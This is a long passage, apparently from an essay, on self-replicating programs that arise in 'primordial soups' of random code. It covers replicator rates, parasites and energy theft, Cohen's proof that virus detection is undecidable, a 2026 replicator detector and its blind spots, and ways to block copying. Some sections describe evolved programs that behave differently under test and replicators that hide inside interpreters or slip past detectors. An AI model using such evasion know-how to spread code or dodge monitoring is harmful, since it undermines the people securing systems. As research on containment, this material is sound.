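SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different place if the result is zero or less. In principle, this is enough to express any computation. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write took 60 bytes. They then designed a variant that reads four values instead of three and counts addresses from the current position, and found a 25-byte replicator in it.

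No replicator arose from random code in either version. The researchers thought replicator length was an important reason but probably not the only one. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular replicator is 256⁻²⁵, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The Avida searches showed that such a figure can greatly underestimate the chance of getting any replicator. No one has proved that 25 and 60 bytes are the minimum lengths.

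Another difference that may matter just as much is that a BFF soup changes long before it has a replicator. Each byte value starts at about 0.4 percent of the soup. In the run that Randazzo and Versari showed in the interview, some values had reached about 2 percent after a few thousand interactions, and one head-moving command later approached 5 percent. They believed copy commands become common because a copy command often copies another copy command. The `+` and `-` commands did not gain much, perhaps because they tend to damage useful code.

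SUBLEQ has no copy command, so a program has to move data by subtraction. Its soups stayed almost perfectly random, and their bytes never became more suitable for building a replicator. The whole replicator would have had to form by chance alone.

### What the soups showed about parasites

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention parasites only when they describe Tierra, and they report none in their own soups. They did not look for parasites systematically because they were studying how replicators first arise. In the interview, a co-author said that colleagues had seen early examples of parasitic behavior, but gave no details.

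The rules allow parasites, because any program can run and overwrite another's code. The tape without commands described above is an extreme case. A replicator copies it and is destroyed in the process, but the tape does nothing to cause this, and the next replicator that runs on its left will erase it. Tierra's parasites had no copying loop, and their main advantage was that this made them shorter than their hosts. A BFF parasite would lack this advantage, because every tape is 64 bytes long.

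Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of a later book by Agüera y Arcas, gives the clearest report of something like parasitism. After a replicator has taken over, shorter pieces of code can begin copying themselves within its tape. Some damage the host's copying code and so destroy the tape they depend on, while others leave the host alone or help it by making spare copies of its code. Agüera y Arcas believes that the pieces tend to become helpful, because those that kill their hosts do not last. The chapter gives no counts of how often each outcome occurred.

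One of the long-tape Forth replicators resembled Ray's social programs in one way. Its loop copied the beginning of the next replicator along the tape instead of its own, which works as long as the neighbors are nearly identical.

### The case for mergers

The 2024 paper claimed only that interaction and self-modification mattered more than a lucky start or random mutation. Agüera y Arcas went further in the book, arguing that very short, unreliable copiers exist almost from the beginning and that some copy better together than apart. In his account, these merge into longer copiers, which merge again, until one copies a whole tape. He called this symbiogenesis, the biologist's term for new organisms arising from the merging of old ones, and considered it a far more important source of novelty than mutation.

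Some observations fit this account. In an early run that Agüera y Arcas describes in a Nautilus essay, imperfect replicators arose almost immediately, but whole-tape copying began only after about 6 million interactions. In a run described in Antikythera's chapter, the first full replicator consisted of modified copies of a shorter one.

He also reported an experiment that seemed to show the mergers were necessary. Stellar Moments' *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2026), a summary of a 2025 conference talk, explains that the system tracked which earlier replicators had contributed to each new one. If this family tree was more than 24 levels deep, the system canceled the interaction and restored both tapes. It canceled only about one interaction in 1,000, yet no takeover occurred.

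But replicators could have appeared without taking over. To find out whether any had, the researchers needed to test individual tapes.

### Counting replicators directly

Knierim and colleagues tested whether a tape was a replicator by running it repeatedly against random partners and checking how much of it survived. This let them count how many programs each method went through before it produced its first replicator. Each interaction counts as two programs because it can change both tapes.

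| Method | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million (2.5 million interactions) |
| Random tapes, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random tapes with the soup's byte frequencies | 1.7 million |
| Random tapes, half commands | 450,000 |
| Random tapes, half commands or the byte 64 | 94,000 |

The soup needed about one-sixth as many programs as uniform sampling, but about three times as many as sampling with byte frequencies taken from a soup shortly before a takeover. Sampling with those frequencies was faster even though it discarded any useful pieces of code the soup had assembled. Most of the soup's advantage over uniform sampling could therefore come from making useful bytes more common, much as Amoeba's soups seemed to do. However, a replicator may already have been spreading when Knierim and colleagues recorded the frequencies, in which case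 the frequencies partly reflect its code.

The last two methods sampled programs without a soup. One gave each byte an even chance of being a command. The other added the byte 64 to the commands, because that byte makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one tape apart. Sampling this way took about one fifty-third as many programs as the soup. Knierim and colleagues put the gap at roughly 25 times, the figure that results from comparing programs with interactions.

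Replacing entire tapes changes far more bytes than running the soup does. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried a gentler process that kept the tapes and changed each byte with a small probability before every test. These are the numbers of programs they had to test per replicator:

| Chance of changing each byte | All values equally likely | Soup's frequencies | Half commands | Half commands or 64 |
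|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 950 million | 35 million | 7.9 million | 1.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 440 million | 19 million | 4.1 million | 990,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 million | 10 million | 2.1 million | 520,000 |

In this version of BFF, the soup changed 1% to 2% of its bytes per interaction before takeover. At those rates, uniform mutation needed 40 to 90 times as many programs as the soup's 5 million, and mutation with the soup's own frequencies needed two to four times as many as the soup. Only the two mixtures that the researchers designed needed fewer programs than the soup.

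Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction in BFF is "not an unusually powerful search operator". That seems right, because anyone who knows which bytes are commands can do better with a simple random process. But interaction doesn't require that knowledge, and it did far better than uniform mutation that changed bytes at a similar rate. It appears to be a modest search method that works without tuning.

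### Two dialects

The 2026 figures do not apply directly to the 2024 runs because Knierim and colleagues mainly used a dialect of BFF whose only copy command also moves the reading head. A minimal copying program takes four bytes in this dialect. They repeated their experiments in several other dialects and reported very similar results, but gave detailed counts only for this one.

The difference could be large. If every tape in a soup of 2¹⁷ is paired, an epoch has 65,536 interactions, so the average of 2.5 million interactions in the 2026 experiments is about 38 epochs. In 2024, 60 percent of the standard runs went 16,000 epochs, or about a billion interactions, without a takeover. Either replicators were much rarer in the 2024 dialect, or the first ones to appear were much worse at spreading than the palindrome, which succeeded about one time in five.

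The new figures still allow a rough check on whether replicators are present at the start. At one replicator per 29 million random tapes, a soup of 131,072 tapes would begin with an average of about 0.005 replicators, or one in every 220 soups. If 22 percent of them spread, about one run in 1,000 would be taken over by a replicator present from the start. The short runs of 2024 had three takeovers in 1,000, including any by replicators that arose in the first 128 epochs. With so few cases, the two figures are compatible.

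### Blocking mergers

Knierim and colleagues also repeated the test of whether mergers are necessary. They defined a merger as the copying of two or more consecutive bytes that no program had copied together before. Mergers build on earlier mergers, so they form a tree. They limited either the tree's depth or its width, which is the number of different sources that had contributed to a string. The system canceled any interaction that exceeded the limit.

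Replicators still appeared, though a limit as low as two slowed their appearance somewhat. Even when the researchers banned copying altogether, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, a replicator arose in 40 percent of runs within 50 million epochs. The limits did, however, prevent replicators from taking over.

So the limits in the 2025 talk's experiment did prevent takeovers, but they did so by reducing the establishment probability q to almost zero, while the rate of appearance λ stayed largely intact. Agüera y Arcas had wrongly taken the missing takeovers as evidence that replicators cannot arise without a long history of mergers.

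### What survives of the 2024 claim

The central observation still holds. Random code repeatedly produced replicators that nobody had written, in several languages and without any score to favor them, and these replicators often took over. The runs without mutation still show that interaction alone is enough to produce them. Interaction is also necessary for takeover, since a replicator that cannot write to other tapes cannot spread.

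The 2026 results undermine the idea that interaction is especially effective at finding replicators, and the stronger idea that replicators must be built up through many mergers. In BFF, a replicator seems simple enough for a suitable random process to produce in one step. That makes the choice of language and byte frequencies more important than the 2024 paper suggested. Within a single dialect, changing only the frequencies cut the number of random tapes needed to find a replicator from 29 million to 94,000, a factor of about 300.

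Mergers may still affect how replicators evolve after they have spread, which Knierim and colleagues did not test. Evolution went further in the soups in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), where programs came to solve mathematical tasks as well as copy themselves.

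## Replicators that must solve tasks and pay for energy

Most programs on real computers must do a job in limited processor time. In the Google soups of 2024, programs had no job, and their behavior didn't affect how much running time they got. Among older systems, Coreworld and Tierra limited how much programs could run, and Avida rewarded them for doing arithmetic. But Tierra and most Avida experiments started with a hand-written replicator, and the copiers that spread in Coreworld were too simple to evolve much. Two experiments from 2026 imposed tasks and budgets on soups of random code.

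### Rewards for arithmetic

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, by Francesco Cicala and colleagues at Google, again used simulated Z80 processors. The soup held 2¹⁹ (524,288) programs of 32 random bytes, divided into 32 groups, each with its own grid. Each group had to compute a polynomial, such as n + 1, n² + n or n³. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the evolved programs computed squares and cubes with loops of repeated addition.

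Before a program could interact with a partner, the system ran it alone on three different values of n between 0 and 15. A program that got any answer wrong interacted with probability 0.3. For a program that got all three right, the probability was 1 − 0.3k/512, where k was the average number of instructions it executed and 512 was the limit. A fast solver was therefore almost certain to interact, while one that used all 512 instructions had a 70 percent chance.

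The partner was a neighbor 95 percent of the time and otherwise came from anywhere in the soup. As in 2024, the system joined the two tapes, ran them and cut them apart again. Solving the task gave a program only the chance to interact. A replicator would eventually overwrite a program that solved the task but could not copy itself.

### From bulky copiers to compact ones

Replicators consistently took over within each run's million epochs. The first kind to spread, which Cicala and colleagues call Load–Push, repeats two instructions along the whole tape. One loads two bytes, and the other pushes them onto the stack, which writes them into the partner's memory. One version is the 01 C5 pattern that filled the Intel 8080's tape in 2024. Because it has no loop, a Load–Push program needs all 32 bytes to copy itself and has no room for arithmetic. As these programs spread, they displaced the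 ones that solved tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell.

As in 2024, replicators based on the block-copy instruction LDIR then took over. Such a replicator needs only four bytes, two to set the destination and two for LDIR itself, which leaves the other 28 free for arithmetic. The number of solved tasks began to grow only after LDIR replicators had appeared.

Cicala and colleagues also ran the soup without tasks, and in another set of runs they disabled LDIR and two related instructions. They did 100 runs of each kind:

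| Block-copy instructions | With tasks | Without tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All working | LDIR replaces Load–Push within 1 million epochs | LDIR replaces Load–Push more slowly |
| Only LDD working | LDD replaces Load–Push, much more slowly than LDIR did | Replacement still incomplete after 10 million epochs |

LDD copies a single byte, so a program using it needs its own loop. The version the researchers tested was 11 bytes long. Disabling LDIR never stopped replication, because Load–Push does not use it, and selection eventually produced another compact design.

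Without tasks, compact copiers can outcompete others because they survive mutation better. The researchers put each type through one, four or eight rounds of mutation and copying, with 100 trials of each. LDIR programs still copied themselves most often and Load–Push programs least often, and all the differences were statistically significant. The number of essential bytes largely explains the order. A change to one random byte misses all four of LDIR's essential bytes 88 percent of the time and all 11 of LDD's 66 percent of the time, whereas every byte of Load–Push is essential.

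Tasks probably accelerated the change because only compact replicators had room to solve them. However, adding tasks also meant that a Load–Push program went on to interact only 30 percent of the time, whereas every program did so without tasks. Load–Push programs therefore went through about three times as many mutations per interaction, which would have favored the more robust copiers even if no program had ever solved a task.

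### What copying cost the workers

Programs that had to copy themselves were worse at their assigned tasks. Cicala and colleagues compared runs in which programs did their own copying with runs in which the system copied one program over the other, with 2,000 runs of each kind. Groups working on quadratic polynomials succeeded in more than 96 percent of runs on average when the system did the copying, compared with about 50 to 60 percent when programs copied themselves. For cubic polynomials, the figures were 21 to 31 percent with system copying and 4 to 7 percent with self-copying.

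Even with rewards, groups that could not exchange programs solved nothing harder than a linear polynomial. Exchange let programs that had solved an easy task spread to another group and evolve to solve a harder one.

Because programs were charged for running time, some evolved to skip copying during the test, when the system discarded the copy. The processor's D register always held zero at the start of an interaction, but during the test it held the input, and only one of the 16 possible inputs was zero. In one program that computed n², the two bytes of the copy instruction, LDIR, came at the end of a longer instruction, so the processor normally read them as part of an address and copied nothing. When D was zero, the program jumped into the middle of the longer instruction, and the processor read the same two bytes as LDIR.

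Skipping a 32-step copy raised the chance of interacting by only about two percentage points (0.3 × 32/512). A minority of other programs stopped early only when D was not zero, and they became more common as the researchers increased the charge. As in Ofria's Avida experiment, selection had produced programs that behaved differently under test. Running one alone on an ordinary input would not have revealed that it was a replicator.

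### Energy and theft

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave programs a limited supply of energy and a way to take it from each other. Their soup held 16,384 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes. Paired programs ran at the same time on their joined tapes, each with its own processor. Every instruction used one unit of energy. Programs received 24 units per epoch and could store up to 255. If the two had E₁ and E₂ units, the first executed the next instruction with probability E₁/(E₁ + E₂), so the program with more energy ran faster.

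The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which takes δ units from the partner, so a program that replicates and uses STEAL is a parasite. In the standard setup, the program keeps 80 percent of what it takes and the rest disappears.

Jha and colleagues estimated the cost of replicating at 11 units, based on an efficient hand-written replicator. A program that neither steals nor loses anything to theft therefore gains 24 − 11 = 13 units per encounter. If δ is 16 and a thief steals once, a program's energy changes as follows:

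| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

When Jha and colleagues paired programs at random, replicators arose and stealing stayed rare. This held for several values of δ, and also when programs could set how much they stole. Game theorists would normally expect stealing to win in such a well-mixed population, because the programs face a prisoner's dilemma. A program gains more by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other gain less than two that don't. In the simple RNA model, too, a parasite with a copying advantage destroys a well-mixed population.

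### Why the thieves did not win

The researchers' main explanation is starvation. Two programs without savings have 48 units between them. Suppose that a thief steals every time it writes and keeps a share α of what it takes. Each write then uses up 1 + (1 − α)δ units of the pair's energy. If the thief needs 11 writes to replicate, the energy runs out first when

48 < 11 × (1 + (1 − α)δ).

With α = 0.8, this happens when δ is above about 17. At δ = 32, each write uses 7.4 units, so the stealing program makes only six writes and leaves a useless mixture of code. Programs that don't steal build up reserves and run faster in later encounters.

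Jha and colleagues turned mutation off to check whether it was simply breaking the STEAL instruction. They began with random programs, made 1 percent of them working replicators, and independently gave 1 percent the STEAL instruction. Thieves never exceeded 20 percent of the population, and stealing was much rarer at δ = 32 than at δ = 16, as the starvation formula predicts. Mutation is therefore not the whole explanation. But with 16,384 programs, only one or two would have started with both abilities by chance, which made it hard for thieves to get started. Putting working thieves into an established population would better test whether they can invade.

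Another experiment fits the starvation account badly. The researchers varied both α and δ, using six values of δ from 4 to 64 and ten runs of each combination. They also shortened STEAL to one byte, which made it easier to evolve. The formula gives a different starvation point for each α:

| Share the thief keeps (α) | Thieves should starve if δ is above | Tested values of δ above that | Thieves in the population |
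|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 5 of 6 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 6.7 | 5 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 13.5 | 4 of 6 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 67 | None | 20% |

If thieves were rare because they starved, they should have done far better in the last row than in the first. Jha and colleagues concluded that wasteful theft alone could not explain the result.

The formula also makes two doubtful assumptions: that savings can be ignored, although a pair can hold up to 510 units, and that a thief can keep draining a partner that has nothing left. If a thief can take only what its partner has, robbing a partner that has 24 units at α = 0.8 destroys at most 4.8 of them. A thief that also started with 24 would then have about 43 units, which is plenty for 11 writes.

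The timing of replication may matter more. In a simplified simulation with 1,000 agents, when two cooperators met, each gained 2 units of energy, and when two defectors met, each lost 0.5. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector gained 3.5 and the cooperator lost 2. One agent's strategy then replaced the other's, and the agent with more energy was more likely to prevail. Defectors took over when the agents' energy was compared after the encounter, because the energy they had just taken helped them win. When it was compared before the encounter, cooperators took over.

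In the second case, the winning strategy gets everything the pair gained, including anything the loser stole. The total is 4 units for two cooperators, 1.5 for a mixed pair and −1 for two defectors. When the timing rule could also evolve, cooperators again took over. This shows how theft could fail without starvation, but it doesn't show that the Z80 programs evolved such timing.

### Uneven energy and paid work

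The results changed when a program's energy supply depended on its location. Well-mixed populations, in which programs were paired at random, remained simple and had little energy. Populations in which programs interacted only with neighbors kept much more energy and evolved more complex replicators. Efficient replicators first appeared in the energy-rich areas and later spread into the energy-poor ones. With random pairing, a program in an energy-rich area could write its copy to an energy-poor location anywhere on the grid, so its descendants might not get the same supply.

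Jha and colleagues also made programs earn energy by adding numbers. They gave free energy only to programs whose reserves had fallen below a threshold. The higher the threshold, the fewer tasks programs solved, so the need for energy encouraged work only when free energy was hard to get.

Programs could add their own input to a fixed number or to their partner's input, which gave a joint sum. Each program received 144 units if both computed the joint sum, or 120 if both worked alone. If only one computed the joint sum, it received 48 and its partner received 168. With free energy available only below 25 percent of capacity, populations mostly settled on the joint sum. Stealing rose while they were learning to compute it, then declined.

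### Does scarcity tame parasites?

The experiments do not establish that parasites disappear when energy is scarce. Jha and colleagues tried energy incomes from 12 to 64 units in preliminary runs, where programs with too little energy starved before they could replicate. The main runs all used an income of 24, so they do not show whether theft becomes rarer as income falls.

Thieves did not always stay rare, and their average share was about 30 percent at two of the six values of δ. In separate runs, the program with more energy always ran first, and a program with more than 128 units of energy could gain more only by stealing or sharing. With δ fixed at 16, stealing spread through a large part of the population in one version of these runs.

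The word "cooperative" is also misleading. The researchers applied it to any program that replicated without STEAL, even though such programs reproduce by overwriting their partners. In one recorded encounter, a thief stole energy from a non-thief twice and ended up with more energy. But the non-thief had already overwritten the thief's first STEAL instruction. When the thief looped back to that instruction, the altered code sent its processor to a halt instruction, and the non-thief copied itself over the whole thief.

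In the researchers' mathematical model, the new copy also inherits the energy left in the program it overwrites. A program that is about to overwrite its partner therefore has an incentive not to steal from it, because theft would waste some of the energy its own offspring would inherit.

Programs also evolved a form of exploitation that the researchers had not supplied. In runs without STEAL, the researchers sometimes deducted the energy for each instruction from the program whose memory contained it, rather than from the program running it. Some programs then evolved to send their processors into the partner's half and copy from there, which used the partner's energy. Jha and colleagues called this mutualistic because the programs depended on each other, but it resembles what Tierra's parasites did. It can't be detected by counting STEAL instructions.

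The researchers excluded theft without loss (α = 1) because it would remove the dilemma they wanted to study. On an ordinary computer, however, a program can use most of the processor time it takes from another. Avida's parasites took processor time from their hosts without losing any, and they usually persisted.

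## Making self-replication impossible or detectable

To keep replicators out of a computing system, one can test programs for the ability to copy themselves or build the system so that copying fails. The best-known result about testing is that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it is a virus (Cohen 1984, *Cure of Computer Viruses*).

### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs so that they include a copy of it, possibly a changed one. Such a program is a parasite, since it runs only when someone runs the program it has entered. The proof would work equally well for other replicators:

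1. Suppose that someone has written a program D that takes any program and always determines correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a new program, CV, that passes its own code to D and waits for the answer.
3. If the answer is "virus", CV does nothing more. If the answer is "not a virus", CV infects another program.
4. Both answers are wrong, because CV infects nothing in the first case and something in the second. So D cannot exist.

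Watching what programs do runs into the same problem as reading their code. Cohen's example was a compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run. A compiler that translates a new version of itself is a virus by Cohen's definition, but it does this only for particular inputs. A monitor would have to determine whether an input will cause copying, which is the original problem.

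The proof shows that every detector fails on some program, but not that it fails often. Cohen pointed out that a detector can be built to catch any particular virus, although someone can also write a virus to evade any particular detector. For example, a virus that begins with 123456 will get past a scanner that looks for files beginning with 1234567. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* used the same kind of search, counting replicators by short byte sequences such as the two bytes of LDIR. The researchers acknowledged that this would miss some variants, but the replicators they counted made up nearly the whole population.

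Cohen was not worried about viruses arising by chance, which he compared to monkeys at keyboards typing one. Some of his viruses were just under 100 bytes long, and the chance that 100 random bytes match one particular program is about 10⁻²⁴¹. Random code has since produced replicators of only a few bytes, but in systems where copying is far easier than on the Unix system he used.

### Running short programs

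Running a program for a fixed number of steps gives an exact answer to the narrower question of whether it copies itself within those steps.

Cohen's argument fails when the test covers only a fixed number of steps. Suppose a test runs each program for 8,192 steps, the limit in the BFF soups of 2024, and reports whether a copy has appeared. To contradict the test, a program would have to run the test on itself and wait for the result. But simulating 8,192 steps takes at least 8,192 steps, so the program reaches the limit before it can copy anything, and the test correctly reports no copy. The exhaustive Avida searches in effect applied such a test to every short program.

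A program can still pass the test by delaying its copying until the test is over, much as a virus Cohen described does its damage only after a certain date. BFF stops every run at the limit, so a program that delays too long can't copy itself in that run. Most programs on an ordinary computer have no such limit, so a clean result means only that the program made no copy during the test.

Copying may also depend on what else is in memory. A BFF program has 256⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible partners, so researchers can try only a sample, which gives an estimate that is often useful. Evans (2017) similarly argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that computer security methods in general can work well in practice even if nothing can work in theory.

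### The 2026 detector

The test that Knierim and colleagues used to count replicators in BFF follows a program through several generations:

1. Join the program to a random tape on its right and run the pair.
2. Discard the left tape, move the right tape into its place, add a new random tape on the right, and run the pair again.
3. Continue until there have been five runs, and repeat the whole chain nine times with different random tapes.

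If the program is a replicator, the right tape holds its offspring after each run. At the end, the detector counts the positions where the left tape has the original byte in at least three of the nine chains. It also counts the positions where at least three of the right tapes have the same byte. The lower count is the program's score, from 0 to 64, and the detector classifies a program that scores 48 or more as a replicator.

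The researchers did not require a score of 64 because many replicators leave a few unimportant bytes uncopied. They called the threshold of 48 somewhat arbitrary but found that any threshold above about 20 gave similar results. Chance alone produces scores near zero, because the probability that at least three of nine random bytes match the original at any one position is about 1 in 200,000.

The odd number of runs allows for replicators that reverse themselves when they copy, such as the palindrome's asymmetrical relatives. After five runs, the left tape is a fourth-generation copy, so it is back in its original orientation. The right tape is still reversed, so the detector compares right tapes only with one another.

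The detector misses programs that copy themselves accurately but to a different position on the other tape. Knierim and colleagues called these semi-replicators. It also misses programs that copy themselves unreliably. If each copying succeeds independently with probability 0.9 and any failure ends the chain, a replicator passes about 97 percent of the time. At a probability of 0.5, it passes about 0.2 percent of the time, although it might still spread in a soup if its copies lasted long enough.

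Copying that depends on several programs is a larger gap, because the detector tests one program against random partners. A test like this would miss Tierra's social programs, which reproduced only next to similar programs. It would also miss Tierra's parasites, because random code almost never contains a copying loop for them to borrow. Choosing partners from the soup would catch more of these cases but also produce false alarms. A BFF replicator can overwrite itself with a copy of a passive tape on its left, so once replicators were common, the detector could mistake tapes that do nothing for replicators.

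Knierim and colleagues found one program that causes a false alarm even with random partners. It is a tape of alternating bytes, 128 and 130, with a four-byte copying program near the beginning. Each run shifts the tape's contents by two positions, which preserves the alternating pattern, so 56 of the 64 bytes still match. But the copying program shifts too, and five runs are too few to reveal that it eventually wraps around the end of the tape and breaks.

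Testing both programs after every interaction would take a lot of computation. Each test takes 45 runs, so every run in the soup would require another 90.

### Universal computers without replicators

Testing would be unnecessary in a medium where replicators cannot exist. Cohen gave the example of a system that can only display files, which can't spread a virus but has few other uses. Von Neumann had built his self-reproducing machine out of a universal computer and constructor, which made it natural to suppose that a medium capable of any computation must also permit replicators.

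Cotler and colleagues disproved this in October 2025 with a one-dimensional cellular automaton they called "non-talking heads". It is based on the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing symbols. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation if the tape starts with the right symbols. The automaton can hold many heads of a universal machine on one tape, but it has three additional rules:

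- Heads that end up next to each other halt permanently.
- A head that moves leaves an arrow in the cell it came from, showing which way it went.
- A head halts if the next cell has an arrow pointing in the direction it is about to move.

A lone head on a fresh tape never breaks the arrow rule. It last left each visited cell on its right by moving left, so the arrows there point left, and it meets them only when moving right. On its left, the directions are reversed. A second head's trail points toward the second head and away from the first, so the first head halts when it reaches that trail.

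Cotler and colleagues proved that each head therefore stays strictly between the starting positions of its two neighbors. If heads start on cells 0, 100 and 200, the middle one can reach only cells 1 to 199.

Replicators are impossible here because no head can carry a pattern's influence far along the tape. If someone places a pattern on a tape that otherwise repeats the same arrangement of heads and symbols in both directions, any copies it produces must lie within a bounded stretch. A stretch of 1,000 cells has room for at most 50 separate copies of a 20-cell pattern, but a replicator must be able to produce any number of copies.

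If the rest of the tape is blank, an outermost head can travel forever, writing the same text repeatedly. But the number of heads never grows, so most of the copies have no head to run them. Cotler and colleagues compared this to a quine, a program that prints its own source code but needs something else to run that code. By this standard, replicators in Tierra and BFF are only partly self-replicating, because they copy their code but rely on the simulator to turn the copy into a working program.

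The drawback of this design is that heads cannot exchange messages, share results or divide up a task. This would severely limit a large computing system, whose processors need to exchange data. A head with neighbors on both sides also has a fixed amount of tape, so it cannot carry out every computation. The theorem covers only this construction, so it doesn't show that every medium without replicators needs such restrictions.

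### Which universal media permit replicators

Cotler and colleagues distinguished two kinds of universality and placed media with replicators between them. Each class in this table contains the one below it:

| Class of cellular automaton | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Locally universal | Run any Turing machine in a region that grows as the machine needs more memory | Non-talking heads, which has no replicators |
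| Universally self-replicating | Also host a replicator that can carry out any computation | Von Neumann's grid |
| Globally universal | Simulate every cellular automaton of the same dimension | The Game of Life |

A globally universal automaton can simulate another entire automaton at once, using a block of its own cells to represent each original cell, so it can simulate an automaton that contains replicators. Not every automaton with replicators is globally universal. Some reversible automata, which can run backward as well as forward, can host replicators but cannot simulate an irreversible automaton of the same dimension.

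The result that the strongest kind of universality always permits replicators depends partly on what counts as a replicator. Cotler and colleagues counted simulated replicators as replicators of the medium that runs the simulation. Nobody has yet fully defined non-trivial self-replication, so they presented this as a natural requirement for any future definition.

Many cases remain open. Rule 110, an automaton with a single row of black and white cells, is locally universal, but nobody knows whether it can host a universal replicator. Even a medium that permits replicators may be very unlikely to produce them, as the SUBLEQ soups suggest.

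### Blocking a step of copying

Ordinary computers have to communicate, but their designers can still interfere with particular steps of copying. A self-copying program needs access to its own code, a place to write the copy, and a way to run it. Disabling one copy instruction is rarely enough, since the Z80 soups evolved replicators that used another.

Giving each program its own memory prevents the writing step. The hardware checks each address a program uses and stops it from reaching another program's memory. Replicators like those in BFF could not overwrite their neighbors, and parasites like Tierra's could not run a neighbor's code, just as they cannot in Avida. But most operating systems still let programs start new ones. On Unix, a program can duplicate itself by calling fork. A program that only calls fork in a loop doubles in number each round, which makes about a million copies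 after 20 rounds. Real computers therefore have, more or less, the single "replicate" instruction that Adami and LaBar imagined. Administrators usually limit this copying by capping the number of programs each user can run.

A second restriction lets a program write to a block of memory or execute what is there, but not both at once. A program can still copy its own code, but the processor will not run the copy. Web browsers and some other programs are exceptions, because they generate machine code as they run and need permission to execute it.

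Another protection is to run only signed code. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from a program's bytes, and the computer checks the signature before running the program. Random code has no valid signature, and changing a single bit of an approved program makes its signature invalid. This stops replicators that arise by chance from running, along with most mutants. But an exact copy of an approved program has the same bytes, so its signature still works, which makes signing better at preventing evolution than at preventing copying.

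For physical replicators, one proposal is to remove the description from the machine. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, adopted this "broadcast architecture", which Merkle had advocated earlier, for machines that build things molecule by molecule. Many small constructors receive instructions from one central computer and store no plans of their own. In Merkle's early design, as the book describes it, a constructor can barely interpret an order such as moving its arm one nanometer to the left. In von Neumann's terms, the constructor A is separate from the description φ, so an escaped constructor has no plans to copy and can't evolve new ones through mutation.

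Freitas and Merkle compared the arrangement to a living cell, where the nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. They called the arrangement inherently safe because no constructor can act alone. But the central computer can still instruct the constructors to multiply, so the system's safety depends on that computer's software.

Freitas and Merkle also helped draft safety guidelines in 1999 and 2000 for machines that do carry their own plans. The guidelines recommend encrypting the plans so that any copying error scrambles them completely. Accurate copies would still work, but no mutant would, so selection would have no useful variation to act on. The guidelines also recommend making replicators depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, which blocks copying by withholding a material rather than information.

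### Limiting what programs share

A system can also restrict the routes copies can take. Cohen identified three conditions that let a virus spread without limit: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and their computers can run any information as a program. Ending all sharing is the safest option, but it removes most of the benefit of connecting computers.

One of Cohen's compromises gives each piece of information a distance that rises by one whenever someone shares it. A program's output takes the largest distance among its inputs, and information above a set distance becomes unusable. With a limit of 3, a virus could cross between users at most three times along any path. The limit does not stop the virus from copying itself within one user's files. Tracing information exactly also takes too much computing, and rough tracing makes more and more harmless information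 unusable.

Restrictions designed for another purpose may not prevent copying. In 1984, Cohen tested a virus on a system designed to stop secrets from flowing to users with lower security clearance. The rules let highly cleared users run programs written by less cleared ones, so the virus spread upward without breaking any rule. Cohen's five earlier attacks on Unix did not rely on programming errors. In each, the virus gained full control of the system within an hour, taking under 30 minutes on average.

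### Interpreters and simulations

Most of these restrictions fail when programs run inside another program. An interpreter reads a program as data and carries out its instructions. Cohen noted that a virus can infect the programs run by a fixed interpreter for a language such as Lisp or BASIC, even though the interpreter itself cannot be infected. Similarly, a processor's built-in instructions may be fixed while the machine code that uses them can be infected.

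A soup inside an interpreter occupies the memory of a single program, so isolating that memory does not separate the soup's members from each other. When one member copies itself, the interpreter only writes data, so the rule about executable memory does not apply. A signature check can cover the interpreter without covering the data it reads. The BFF and Z80 replicators arose inside ordinary programs on modern computers, and isolating those programs from others on the same machine did not prevent them. Ray's virtual machine likewise protected only the computers outside it.

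Even the theorem about non-talking heads does not rule out self-replication inside a simulation. One head with unlimited tape can carry out any computation, including a simulation of Tierra in which programs copy themselves and parasites presumably evolve. The theorem would still hold, because one head can change only one place on the tape at a time, while Cotler and colleagues' definition requires all of a replicator's copies to be active. This distinction matters little if the concern is what the simulated programs do.

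Limits on time and memory do hold at higher levels. The BFF palindrome takes about 256 steps to copy itself. If an interpreter took 10 steps to run each of these, copying would take 2,560 steps, within BFF's limit of 8,192. If it took more than 32 steps for each, copying would not finish in one run. The interpreter would also have to fit on the tape, which would probably be harder. A medium too weak to run any interpreter would be safe at every level, but Cohen observed that almost every system useful for science or software development needs to interpret information in general ways.

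Detection also becomes harder. Building a detector like the one for BFF requires knowing where each program begins and ends and how to run it. Someone who monitors only machine code would see an interpreter working normally, even if a replicator were spreading in its data. The compression measure from 2024 can be computed without knowing the language, so it might reveal a takeover inside an interpreter if the copies were stored as similar strings of bytes. But it detects a replicator only after it has spread, and it could miss copies that the interpreter stored in encrypted form.

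## From laboratory rates to the computing of a civilization

Isolation, signing and detection all make it harder for replicators to spread. How well they have to work depends on how often replicators would arise without them. No one seems to have published an estimate of that rate for a civilization's computers. The closest is Adami and LaBar's calculation that a thousand fast processors would need 50,000 years to find one particular Avida program. The astrophysicist Tomonori Totani has asked whether the universe contains enough stars with habitable planets for life to have begun by chance, according to Space.com's *Is life a gamble?* The rates from the experiments allow a similar calculation for programs.

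### The estimate and its four terms

The expected number of takeovers in a given period is

E = N × f × p × q.

- N is the number of programs that run during the period.
- f is the fraction of them that run where they can overwrite other programs and where the system later runs the result.
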